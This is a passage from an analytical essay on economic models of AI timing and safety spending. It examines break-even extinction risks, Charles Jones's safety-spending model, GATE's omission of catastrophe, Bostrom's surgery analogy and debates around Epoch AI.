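30 / 12,800 ≈ 0.24 percentage points

Speeding up full automation by a year would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 400. Jones's planner accepts far higher risks, but in return for a permanent rise in consumption, whereas a one-year speed-up is worth only about a quarter of one year's income.

The break-even risk depends heavily on the assumptions. Allowing for how much richer people will be cuts the $30 trillion gain to about $11 trillion, as calculated earlier, and lowers the break-even risk from 0.24 to 0.09 percentage points. The calculation also treats the danger as immediate. If it instead arrives with full automation in ten years, discounting the loss at 5 percent raises the break-even risk from 0.24 to about 0.39 percentage points.

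The figure of 116 is also uncertain. The studies Lashkari cites suggest that the value of a life rises no faster than income, and perhaps only half as fast. If it rises more slowly than income, poorer people would value their lives at more than 116 times their income, so the break-even would be lower. The calculation also applies what people pay to avoid small personal risks to the death of everyone at once, and gives no value to future generations. Including future generations would lower the break-even further, perhaps by a lot, although including the lives that earlier AI might save would raise it.

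Finally, the calculation treats the added risk as fixed. If mitigation could remove most of that risk for much less than $30 trillion, the world could pay for it and still have a net gain.

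## How much growth models with risk would spend on safety

The planner in GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 growth model, can buy chips, research and ordinary capital, but it has no safety budget. In Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), AI arrives whatever anyone does, and the planner decides only how much income to spend on making it less likely to kill everyone.

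### What safety is worth

Jones at first thought the question of how much to spend on AI safety was too open-ended for standard economics, but Covid-19 changed his mind. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to limit that risk. Many experts think AI will be at least that dangerous over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

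Jones admits that the analogy has many limits, and there is little sign that 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans would have been willing to pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The economist Judith Chevalier raised another difficulty in a comment, *Existential AI risk* (2025). People who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first, whereas a country that prevents an AI catastrophe also protects every country that paid nothing.

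The value of a statistical life is a firmer starting point. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, but it is a single payment to protect all of a person's remaining years. Spread over 20 years, it comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

This is the value of removing the whole risk. Nobody knows how to do that, so the planner also needs to know how much each dollar spent on safety reduces the risk.

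### The spending rule

Jones's planner divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The planner maximizes

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, with c + x = y

V is the welfare people will get from the rest of their lives if they survive, and β is a fraction that discounts it. Moving a dollar from consumption to safety loses u′(c), the welfare from one more dollar of consumption. It gains the reduction in risk multiplied by what is at stake. The best plan makes the two equal:

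u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Now multiply both sides by x, divide them by c × u′(c), and let s be the share of income that goes to safety. The result is

s/(1 − s) = (−x × δ′(x)/δ(x)) × δ(x) × (βV/(c × u′(c)))

The left side is safety spending divided by consumption. The right side is the effectiveness of spending times the risk times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

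Jones then fills in numbers that he considers low. He takes an effectiveness of 0.01, so that spending 1 percent more would cut a risk of 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The rule gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or about 1.8 percent of GDP. In a talk on the paper that July, Jones got the same 1.8 percent from an effectiveness ten times higher and a risk ten times lower. He ended the talk by asking what evidence there is that mitigation spending works.

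### From 2 percent of GDP to 16 percent

The full model needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent without spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. The planner has ten years before the danger arrives, and the solution is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety in each of them, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

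Most of the jump from 1.8 percent comes from effectiveness, which is 0.275 in this solution instead of 0.01. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Safety spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
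| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| The planner also values one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also solved the model 10 million times with randomly chosen settings, including an initial risk from zero to 2 percent. The planner spends at least 1 percent of GDP on safety in 65 percent of these runs, and average spending is 8.1 percent of GDP. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average is 20.7 percent.

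In a third of the original runs, the planner spends nothing on safety, because the risk is tiny or because money does little to reduce it. In these runs, even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending. With the other settings at their baseline values, the planner spends nothing when the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

The 8.1 percent average combines the choices of planners who each know how dangerous AI is and how well safety spending works in their own run. A real government has to pick one budget without knowing either, so the average is hard to apply to its decision.

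### Ten years of spending for the price of one

The percentages also appear too high, because the model seems to include the cost of only one year of spending but the benefit of ten. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years would total 1.58 years of GDP, but Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth only about 0.6 years of GDP.

The figures per person show the same problem. Spending a year's GDP, which is $86,000 per American, cuts the baseline risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth $25,000 per person.

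The likely cause is that the model's unit of time is a decade, while the value of life is in years of consumption. Measured in decades, it would be 18 instead of 180. (In his introduction, Jones does spread the $100,000 over 10 to 20 years. His slides from August 2025 still have the same settings and results as the March paper.)

With the value of life in decades and everything else unchanged, the baseline planner spends nothing on safety until the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. By a rough estimate, four in five of the random runs would also call for no safety spending, up from one in three.

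The paper's results still apply to higher risks, because its equation multiplies risk by the value of life. Making the value of life ten times smaller therefore has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. With that smaller value, the 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones reports for a risk of 0.5 percent is the right answer for a risk of 5 percent, and his baseline of 15.8 percent is right for a risk of 10 percent. The median estimates in the survey of AI researchers he cites vary between 5 and 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. If the planner also values one future generation, spending rises to about 5 percent of GDP even at a risk of 1 percent.

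Someone who puts the risk at several percent, or who cares about people not yet born, can easily defend a large safety budget. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that a probability of 1 percent is enough to justify economically large action. That claim is harder to defend, because at 1 percent the case depends on finding safety measures that work much better than those in his baseline.

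Research projects good enough to justify spending $100 billion a year on safety might exist. In his August slides, Jones calls that amount, about a third of 1 percent of American GDP, "straightforward to justify". It is about $300 per American, so if a life is valued at $10 million, a year's spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. In the baseline, the first $100 billion lowers the risk by only about 0.001 points. But the baseline's formula was fitted to what a whole year's GDP might achieve, and the most promising projects could easily lower the risk several times more per dollar, though nobody has measured their effect.

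### What the world spends now

Whatever the right figure is, actual spending is tiny by comparison. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated directory from a grant-making platform, lists 13 funders. Their figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The totals count some grants twice, and many of the entries are best guesses.

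According to Jones's paper, most scenarios justify spending one percent of American GDP on safety. That is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times what these funders expect to give in 2026. Even if the 1.8 percent from the low case has to cover ten years of spending, it comes to about $56 billion a year, or 30 times what they expect to give.

The directory leaves out AI companies' own safety spending, which is hard to estimate. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that this share does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If 6 percent of the capital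 spending that the five largest builders of AI infrastructure forecast for 2026 went to safety, that would be about $45 billion. This figure is surely far too high, since much of that capital goes to serving customers.

The total also depends on what counts as safety. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A company might count that as safety spending or as an ordinary cost of running powerful models.

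Chevalier's comment suggests that governments may spend far less than Jones's amounts even if he is right. She looked at defense against asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone, and roughly estimated that the United States spent about $3 billion to lower the ten-year chance of an asteroid destroying the country by 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones uses for someone with 30 years left to live. Yet only 9 percent of adults in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense.

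Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but she argues that voters struggle to judge small probabilities and that countries have an incentive to let others pay. That incentive is stronger with AI, because a country that holds back also gives up profits that its rivals might take.

### Safety and speed may not be separate choices

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed Jones's paper at a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research in July 2025. (His slides are dated 2023, which must be a mistake.) He admired the attempt but questioned whether a planner can choose safety spending and the pace of AI separately. He noted that most of the safety measures Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also affect how AI develops. For example, requiring companies to test a system thoroughly before releasing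 it costs money and takes time.

In Jones's model, safety spending can't slow AI down, because income is fixed in advance. This is partly deliberate. He asked how long to run a dangerous AI in his earlier model, and here he assumes that AI will be developed and asks what to do about the danger. But his August slides list slowing down as one possible way to reduce the risk, and in both the paper and the slides he raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax would both fund safety and slow AI, so his model can't be used to evaluate it properly.

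Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives a more precise answer by distinguishing where the resources for safety come from. An AI company can take computing power from its customers or from research on more capable AI. If it takes the computing power from customers, every new capability arrives on the same date as before, so the company can choose safety and speed separately. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18-month transition, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent.

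If the computing power for safety comes from capability research, AI development slows down. Gan finds that this can be the cheaper option, especially for companies that devote most of their computing power to research. According to one leading AI company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, a company like that would get its next unit of safety compute most cheaply from capability research, which would also slow AI development.

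### Disputed risks and a one-time decision

Lashkari also doubted the risk estimates. Jones cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, and Lashkari listed several biases that might distort their answers, including overconfidence and the wording of the questions. He quoted the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who called the survey part of "a well-funded panic campaign", and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI research association, who wanted a careful risk analysis instead.

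A survey's funding is little evidence of whether its answers are right, but Dietterich reasonably objects that the researchers were giving opinions about something that has never happened. Jones avoids relying on the survey by using a baseline risk of 1 percent, well below the survey's medians. That defense becomes weaker once the model includes the cost of all ten years of spending, because the model's answer then depends on whether the true risk is closer to 1 percent or 5 percent.

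Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe isn't necessarily a reason to spend less on safety. Lashkari suggested considering a planner who dislikes unknown odds and prepares for the worst plausible probability. Such a planner would usually spend more on safety than one who trusts a middle estimate.

He also asked about catastrophes that don't kill people, such as a permanent concentration of political power, which the value of a statistical life doesn't cover. A planner who worried about them would want a larger safety budget than Jones calculates, but it is unclear how to work out how much larger.

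Lastly, Lashkari pointed out that the analysis is static. The planner picks one level of spending and faces the danger once, with no chance to learn how serious it is and adjust. Jones varies the wait from 5 to 20 years but otherwise leaves the question open. Timing could matter a good deal. In Gan's model, it is better to give safety a larger share of computing power relative to customers early in the transition, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. Jones's planner spends the same share of income every year.

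### Two planners with different menus

GATE's planner puts 24 percent of gross world product into AI in 2025, while Jones's puts about 16 percent of American GDP into safety if the risk is 10 percent. The economics behind the two results is much the same. Both planners act for an average household, discount the future, and give up consumption now for later benefits. Relative risk aversion is 1.45 in GATE and 2 in Jones's model, but this gap is modest compared with the difference in what the planners can buy.

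The results don't contradict each other, because neither planner rejected what the other one bought. Similarly, if a family asks a broker only about retirement savings and an insurance agent only about fire insurance, each might recommend a large sum, and both could be right.

A planner can't work out spending on AI and spending on safety separately and then add the two sums. Every dollar spent on AI leaves less for consumption, which makes the next dollar of safety harder to afford. More AI may also create more danger for safety research to reduce, and better safety research makes AI a more attractive investment.

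Lashkari sketched a planner who faces both choices at once. With slightly different letters from his, the planner's problem is

W(z, k) = max over a and x of (1 − π(x, z, k)) × (u(z − a − x) + β × E[W(z′, k′)])

Here a is investment in AI, x is safety spending, and both come out of the same resources z. The chance of catastrophe is π, and k is what people have learned about the danger. W is the planner's expected welfare from now on. This year's choices determine next year's resources and knowledge, z′ and k′, and E averages over their possible values. Depending on the parameter values, the planner might spend heavily on both AI and safety, or hold back on AI until safety research has had time to work. Lashkari states the problem but does not solve it. Solving it would require an estimate of how much each extra dollar of AI investment raises the risk, which neither GATE nor Jones's model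 contains.

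## Do these results tilt advice toward faster development?

Until someone solves a problem like Lashkari's, advice on AI investment has to come from models that leave out catastrophe. Potlogea and Ho's June 2025 article is the clearest case of advice drawn from GATE. It moves from a simulated optimum to a view about what the world should do.

### From an optimum to an "update"

Potlogea and Ho argue that if GATE's $25 trillion figure is even close to right, current investment is too cautious, rather than excessive as people who call it a bubble believe. Although they have doubts about the model, they say its results should make us somewhat more inclined to think that the world invests too little.

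Potlogea and Ho recommend an update, which in Bayesian statistics means becoming more or less confident of something in light of evidence. Taken literally, this is advice about what to believe rather than how much to spend. But the belief is that the world spends less than it should, so the advice still favors spending more.

GATE's results can be read as a case for faster AI development, even with the caveats attached to them. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE calls the outputs conditional forecasts and the quantities unreliable, and Potlogea and Ho say that their lessons are only qualitative. But "the world is underinvesting in AI" is a qualitative lesson, and it doesn't depend on whether the right figure is $25 trillion or $5 trillion. The documentation's warning is also about prediction, so someone could accept that the simulation won't match reality and still conclude that the world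 should move closer to it.

The article gives weak, provisional advice. It offers one reason for more investment, which readers are supposed to weigh against the harms. It doesn't propose subsidies or lighter regulation, or claim that this reason outweighs the harms.

The more prominent parts of the article are less careful. The subtitle says that GATE "supports much larger investments", and the heading of the investment section says that Potlogea and Ho had underestimated how much the world could be underinvesting. The harms come up once, in the last sentence of that section, and neither the opening summary nor the conclusion returns to them. (Epoch AI's launch page, *GATE*, has the ambiguous phrase "suggests large AI investments", which could be a prediction or a recommendation.)

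Updating on the model's results can be sound even though the model contains no harms. Suppose an official believes that an extra $1 trillion of AI investment would bring $2 trillion in benefits and $3 trillion in expected harm. She opposes it because she expects the world to lose $2 trillion overall. She then concludes from GATE's results that the benefits would be $5 trillion. If her estimate of the harm stays the same, she now expects a net gain of $1 trillion and is right to change her mind.

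But GATE may also give her a reason to revise her estimate of the harm. Potlogea and Ho's other main lesson is that growth takes off more easily than they expected, well before AI can do every task. If they are right, each dollar invested speeds up the transformation more, which may leave less time to find and fix whatever is wrong with the technology. If she doubles the expected harm to $6 trillion, she is back to a loss of $2 trillion. Potlogea and Ho apply their lesson about speed to the benefits but not to the harms.

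### The tilt argument and its missing premise

The objection that GATE tilts advice toward speed goes like this:

1. GATE counts the gains from developing AI faster.
2. GATE counts no losses from developing AI faster.
3. Readers take GATE's optimum as guidance.
4. So the guidance errs toward speed.

GATE plainly counts the gains. The planner spends trillions of dollars early because full automation is worth more the sooner it comes.

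The claim about losses is nearly right. In GATE, the only downsides of faster development are the money spent and the output lost. The model leaves out the dangers that led Golub, in the review Epoch AI published, to doubt that there is too little AI research.

Even if readers follow the model, its results tilt advice toward faster development only if the losses it leaves out are larger than the gains it leaves out. GATE omits cures as well as disasters. In Jones's models, longer lives justified far more risk than extra consumption did. A model that leaves out both a danger and a larger benefit would recommend too little AI, so we can't tell which way GATE errs just because it omits catastrophe.

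The missing premise may still be true, and believing it doesn't require an extreme view of AI. On the earlier estimates, which counted extra consumption but no medical benefits, a one-year speed-up starts to do more harm than good when it adds between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Someone has good grounds for saying that GATE's advice errs toward speed if they think a crash program of $25 trillion a year would add several points, but not if they think it would add almost nothing.

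### What Zvi Mowshowitz objected to

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI and thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. When Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, he pointed out that the model ignores the chance that people lose control of AI or all die. But he was more worried about the missing regulatory, legal and social frictions, because without them GATE is little help in predicting what happens if AI doesn't take off, which he considered the more interesting question. He acknowledged that Epoch AI discloses this gap in its paper.

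Mowshowitz put extinction on a list of objections that miss the point. Whether the economy would grow explosively if AI stayed under control is a factual question, and saying that AI won't stay under control doesn't answer it. He found very high growth highly plausible if AI did stay under control.

Assuming survival is reasonable for GATE's growth results, but not for its results on the best level of investment if AI investment affects the chance of survival. A smoker can sensibly ask how much money he will need at 80 if he lives that long. It makes much less sense for him to ask how many cigarettes a day he would enjoy most, assuming they don't kill him, because the number he smokes affects whether they do.

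The frictions that worried Mowshowitz also matter for investment. If laws or public resistance delay the use of AI, data centers built early will earn less, so the best level of early spending will be lower. GATE could therefore overstate how much to invest even if AI were perfectly safe.

### Whether anyone follows the numbers

There is little public evidence that anyone has used GATE's optimum as guidance, although Epoch AI's technical paper, *GATE*, offers the model for testing policies. The economists who discussed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* joked that its growth forecast for 2027 nearly made them fall out of their chairs, which suggests they did not treat it as guidance. The largest AI companies have spent a small fraction of what the model's planner would spend, and their spending was rising fast before GATE existed.

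Government documents would be stronger evidence. The Council of Economic Advisers advises the US president, so its report *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) is a promising place to look, but it doesn't cite GATE. The Council clearly knows Epoch AI's work, since eight of the report's fourteen charts use Epoch AI's data on subjects such as training costs and computing clusters.

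The Council's report puts growth estimates that leave out catastrophe next to a case for faster development. It collects studies of how much AI could raise GDP, mostly over about ten years. The lowest estimates are around 1 percent, from the economist Daron Acemoglu among others, and the highest is 45 percent, from a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements. The Council then praises quicker permits for data centers, tax relief on computing equipment and fewer state-level barriers, all of which would speed up AI. It lists many costs of excessive regulation, such as higher prices and less innovation, but doesn't discuss what regulation of AI might prevent.

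The Council says deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to growth each year for two decades, or about 6 to 17 percent of GDP by 2045. That figure comes from its own 2025 study of deregulation across the whole economy and doesn't depend on the AI estimates. The AI estimates show how much is at stake, but the Council never uses them to calculate how fast AI should be developed.

The Council draws a shaky inference from recent AI spending. It says that AI-related investment, which raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, seems to rule out the lowest estimates. But a new data center counts toward GDP when a company pays for it, even if it later stands idle, and the Council admits in a footnote that the 1.3 percent comes before any gains in productivity. A spending boom is therefore weak evidence about what AI will add over ten years, and treating it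 as strong evidence makes investment seem justified simply because it is happening.

The Council also excludes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks that humans can. It cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth reaches 45 percent a year once AI can do every human task, but says that AGI's implications, "both economic and otherwise", deserve further study and are generally outside its scope. This is more even-handed than GATE in one way, because the Council sets aside the most extreme benefits along with the most extreme dangers.

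But the policies would speed up more than narrow AI. The Council notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or something beyond it. Quicker permits for data centers help those companies do that as much as they help a firm that wants a better chatbot. An analysis of narrow AI therefore can't show that speeding up both would be good.

In April, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, repeated the estimates, the exclusion of AGI and the case for deregulation. Journalists had already reported the message. The headline of Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) attributes that view to the White House's economic advisers.

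Still, it's hard to show that the estimates changed anything. President Trump signed the two executive orders cited by the Council before it published its review, one in July 2025 and the other in December. The growth estimates look more like support for policies the administration had already chosen. So far, there is almost no evidence for the premise that readers follow GATE's optimum. There is somewhat more evidence that readers follow growth estimates in general, since at least one government has used them to argue for faster development.

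### Jaime Sevilla's 15 percent

Some people favor faster development after counting the risk, and they would presumably still favor it if Epoch AI added a catastrophe to GATE. Jaime Sevilla, who leads Epoch AI and contributed to GATE's code and writing, put the chance that AI ends up net bad for humans at 15 percent in 2025. He said that, on balance, he supports developing it faster so that people can benefit earlier. He stressed that these were his own views and that Epoch AI's staff hold a range of others.

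Sevilla isn't very worried about a violent AI takeover. He worries more about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. His 15 percent therefore covers more than the catastrophes in Jones's models, and may include some outcomes that are merely bad. He expects close to full automation of society by about 2045, and said getting explosive growth in ten years rather than twenty could make a big difference to the health of his older relatives.

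He also described a trade that he would refuse. If waiting 100 years would cut the risk from 15 percent to 1 percent, he wouldn't wait, because almost everyone he knows would be dead by then. If waiting would make the risk a hundred times smaller, he would consider it seriously. (He added that he doesn't think people face a choice like this.)

Sevilla's view is coherent, and it shows that someone can support speed without ignoring danger. But the right pace depends on how much the risk changes with the speed of development, which the 15 percent figure doesn't measure. If the risk would be 15 percent at any speed, going slowly only delays the benefits. If five more years of preparation would cut it to 10 percent, the delay might be well worth it. Considering a 100-year wait obscures this more practical question, because nearly everyone alive today would miss the benefits.

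### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025, three other contributors to GATE left Epoch AI to start the company Mechanize. Ege Erdil had started the GATE project, Tamay Besiroglu had coordinated it, and Matthew Barnett had worked on the text and parameters. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI systems ordinary jobs. Its eventual aim is to automate the whole economy.

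The founders' published case is close to GATE's results. They said fully automating labor would probably cause explosive growth, which could bring vast abundance, much higher living standards and goods nobody can imagine today. They wanted to make this happen as soon as possible.

Erdil and Besiroglu had argued in 2023, before they built the model, that automation could produce explosive growth. It is more likely that the same beliefs led them to build both the model and the company than that the model led them to start the company.

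The announcement angered many people who worry about AI risk. Some had thought of Epoch AI as a safety organization, partly because Open Philanthropy had funded it, and felt that safety money had trained people who were now speeding up AI. One critic asked whether Epoch AI owed its donors a refund. Others defended the founders, arguing that they had been openly skeptical of the usual arguments about AI risk for years, that Epoch AI had never promised to take a side, and that one more startup probably wouldn't speed up AI by much.

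Most of this argument was about loyalty, which has no bearing on whether faster automation is a good idea. One reply did address automation itself. Powerful people and institutions now need other people's labor, which gives them a reason to trade with the public instead of taking what they want. Full automation would remove that reason, and the founders' abundance might then exist without most people having a claim to it.

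GATE can't help with that worry because it models a single household that owns everything. Its labor eventually becomes almost worthless next to the digital workers', but the household still consumes whatever the economy doesn't reinvest. The founders' announcement depends on real people also keeping a share of what the economy produces after their labor loses its value. The founders may be right, since people could own shares in AI companies or vote for governments that tax those companies, but they would need to argue for it. A low estimate of the risk of a violent takeover doesn't cover the danger that people lose that share, which is close to the danger that worries Sevilla most.

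### Bostrom's risky surgery

The most detailed argument for speed that takes catastrophe seriously is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about human extinction. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

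His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, he assumes, everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years on average. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. Bostrom has said that he doesn't mean that such a risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy goes up.

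Bostrom's next model allows the launch to be delayed. Safety research lowers the risk during the delay, but people keep dying of ordinary causes. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research progresses rapidly, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Never launching is best only if the risk starts extremely high and hardly falls.

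Overall, Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He warns, though, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### How well the surgery argument holds up

The 97 percent limit depends on counting a year of life in the 35th century as much as next year. Bostrom also finds that a 3 percent discount rate makes the best launch date later. In the choice between launching now and never launching, that rate would lower the highest acceptable risk from 97 to about 44 percent, and GATE's 5 percent rate would lower it to about 32 percent. These are new calculations, which assume a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year before launch. The limit depends just as much on the gain in lifespan. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent even without discounting.

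These limits are still high. But they apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, and almost everyone who opposes a launch now would accept one later. For advice about speed, the more useful number is how much extra safety would justify waiting one more year.

If a launch is delayed by a year, the people who die that year lose their chance at a very long life. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. If Sevilla's 15 percent is the chance that a launch kills everyone, the delay is worthwhile by Bostrom's undiscounted measure if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. With a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, the threshold would be about 2 percentage points, but that rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The real rate is much lower because most people are young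 and won't die for decades.

Conversely, bringing the launch forward by a year helps people alive today only if it adds less than about 0.6 percentage points of risk. That threshold is somewhat higher than the break-even risks calculated from consumption alone, as expected when AI also saves lives. But even under Bostrom's assumptions, which are about as favorable to speed as a serious model gets, a one-year acceleration isn't justified if it makes extinction 1 percentage point more likely.

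The other big assumption is that only people alive today matter. Bostrom states this in his subtitle and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper reached a very different result when it counted them, because even a very long delay can then be best if it lowers the risk of extinction. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would lose about a hundred-thousandth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.001 percentage points.

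*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier calculation of this kind, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a reasonable gamble for humanity. It also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to accept more risk than that. This is a problem for leaving the timing to the people building AI. An elderly executive has more to gain from an early launch than a child does, so the best launch date for him could be too early for everyone else.

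The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that a decision about AI has to weigh benefits as well as risks, but objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a good chance of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and patients do accept dangerous operations when the alternative is worse. But a patient signs a form first. (Delay also affects people who never agreed to it, such as those who will die waiting for a cure, so a vote would have to offer both options.)

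Haggstrom is especially afraid that policymakers will take Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* literally. When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he began by saying that it leaves out important factors, and advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. In the discussion that followed, one critic predicted that people would quote it anyway as general support for acceleration. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered, but that it was worth working out what the standpoint implies.

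The critic's worry about Bostrom's models is much the same as the worry about GATE, but Bostrom's readers can change the risk or the rate of safety progress and see how the launch date changes. People who favor speed and people who oppose it can therefore find out which number they disagree about. GATE leaves out catastrophe, so its planner spends the same amount whatever the risk is.

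## Can the risks be stated separately?

A defender of GATE could answer that a growth model should leave out catastrophe. Economists should work out what AI would do for the economy, other people should estimate how dangerous it is, and readers can combine the two. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published this defense of GATE, but its staff have made parts of it when discussing other topics.

Part of the defense for leaving out catastrophe is that a model should do one job. A structural engineer can work out how much weight a bridge will carry and leave earthquakes to a geologist. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, has said something similar about the organization, but applying it to GATE is an inference.

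The same goes for the argument that the probability of catastrophe is too uncertain to put into a model. Sevilla has said that the evidence about risk is too weak for Epoch AI to write about, but he was explaining how it chooses topics rather than what it includes in its models.

Potlogea and Ho defended the model's simplicity directly when they declined to keep adding frictions for fear of forcing a particular answer. They were talking about obstacles to growth, so applying their argument to catastrophe is again a reconstruction. The defense also works only if readers can weigh the danger for themselves. In their parenthesis about negative externalities, Potlogea and Ho assume that readers can do this but don't show them how.

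### The exchange between Claybrough and Sevilla

In early 2025, before three of Sevilla's colleagues left to found Mechanize, Jonathan Claybrough criticized Epoch AI on an online forum. He argued that it speeds up AI development by telling investors and policymakers how valuable AI will be and which bottlenecks to work around, and by building benchmarks for developers to aim at. He saw little in its work to offset this. His main example was a podcast episode in which its researchers talked at length about AI replacing human workers within 5 to 10 years, without hinting at any danger. He called this "burying the lede", a journalist's phrase for hiding the most important part of a story.

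Claybrough said his question was sincere and listed some possible explanations. For instance, Epoch AI might think catastrophe is unlikely, or it might be waiting for a better time to raise the subject.

Sevilla replied in a personal capacity and warned that other managers might not endorse his account. "At management level, we are choosing to not talk about risks," he wrote, adding that management had also chosen not to work publicly on measuring the risks. He gave three reasons. The staff disagreed about the danger, which made it hard to speak from a consensus. Talking about risk might alienate people who were skeptical of it. And the evidence was "below what we are comfortable writing about".

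He also rejected the idea of gaining influence first and raising the alarm later. Epoch AI might say more if it found more evidence or built better tools for discussing risk, but otherwise people should expect about the same amount. He pointed out that the podcast's speakers had discussed how people's share of the economy might shrink. Epoch AI had studied that question and was moderately confident in its answer, which would fit either an AI takeover or a peaceful transition.

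Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought it would be "annoying and preachy" if worried people mentioned the danger in everything they produced. He also doubted that listeners to such a specialized podcast needed to be told about it. Another commenter agreed that not every episode had to cover risk but thought it would be odd never to mention it, because listeners might conclude that well-informed people weren't worried. Someone else answered that plenty of well-informed people say publicly that they are worried, so listeners would notice the disagreement and look into it. A later commenter called Claybrough's post "extremely prescient", presumably because of Mechanize.

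Nanda's point is weaker for GATE than for a podcast. Epoch AI built the model partly for economists and policymakers, who may not know the arguments about AI risk. People can also repeat a figure like $25 trillion without the discussion around it.

Sevilla's reasons also differ in strength. Staff disagreement is a good reason not to publish one official probability, but GATE already handles disagreement about other numbers by letting users choose their own. The fear of alienating skeptics may be sensible, since Epoch AI can't inform people who ignore it. But because of that fear, readers can't take Epoch AI's silence as a sign that its researchers consider the risk small. The weakness of the evidence is the best of the three reasons and the one that later events could most easily change.

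### What Epoch AI has published since

In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Sevilla described the organization as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society. Epoch AI may point out what a policy would do, and its staff may give their own opinions, but it makes no official policy recommendations.

Fifteen days later, Potlogea and Ho argued that the world may be investing too little in AI. Their article doesn't break the rule, because it appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts represent their authors' views and not necessarily the organization's. But the $25 trillion figure comes from Epoch AI's own model, which counts the losses from delaying AI but leaves out the harm AI could do. That omission makes it hard to use the model and stay neutral between speed and caution.

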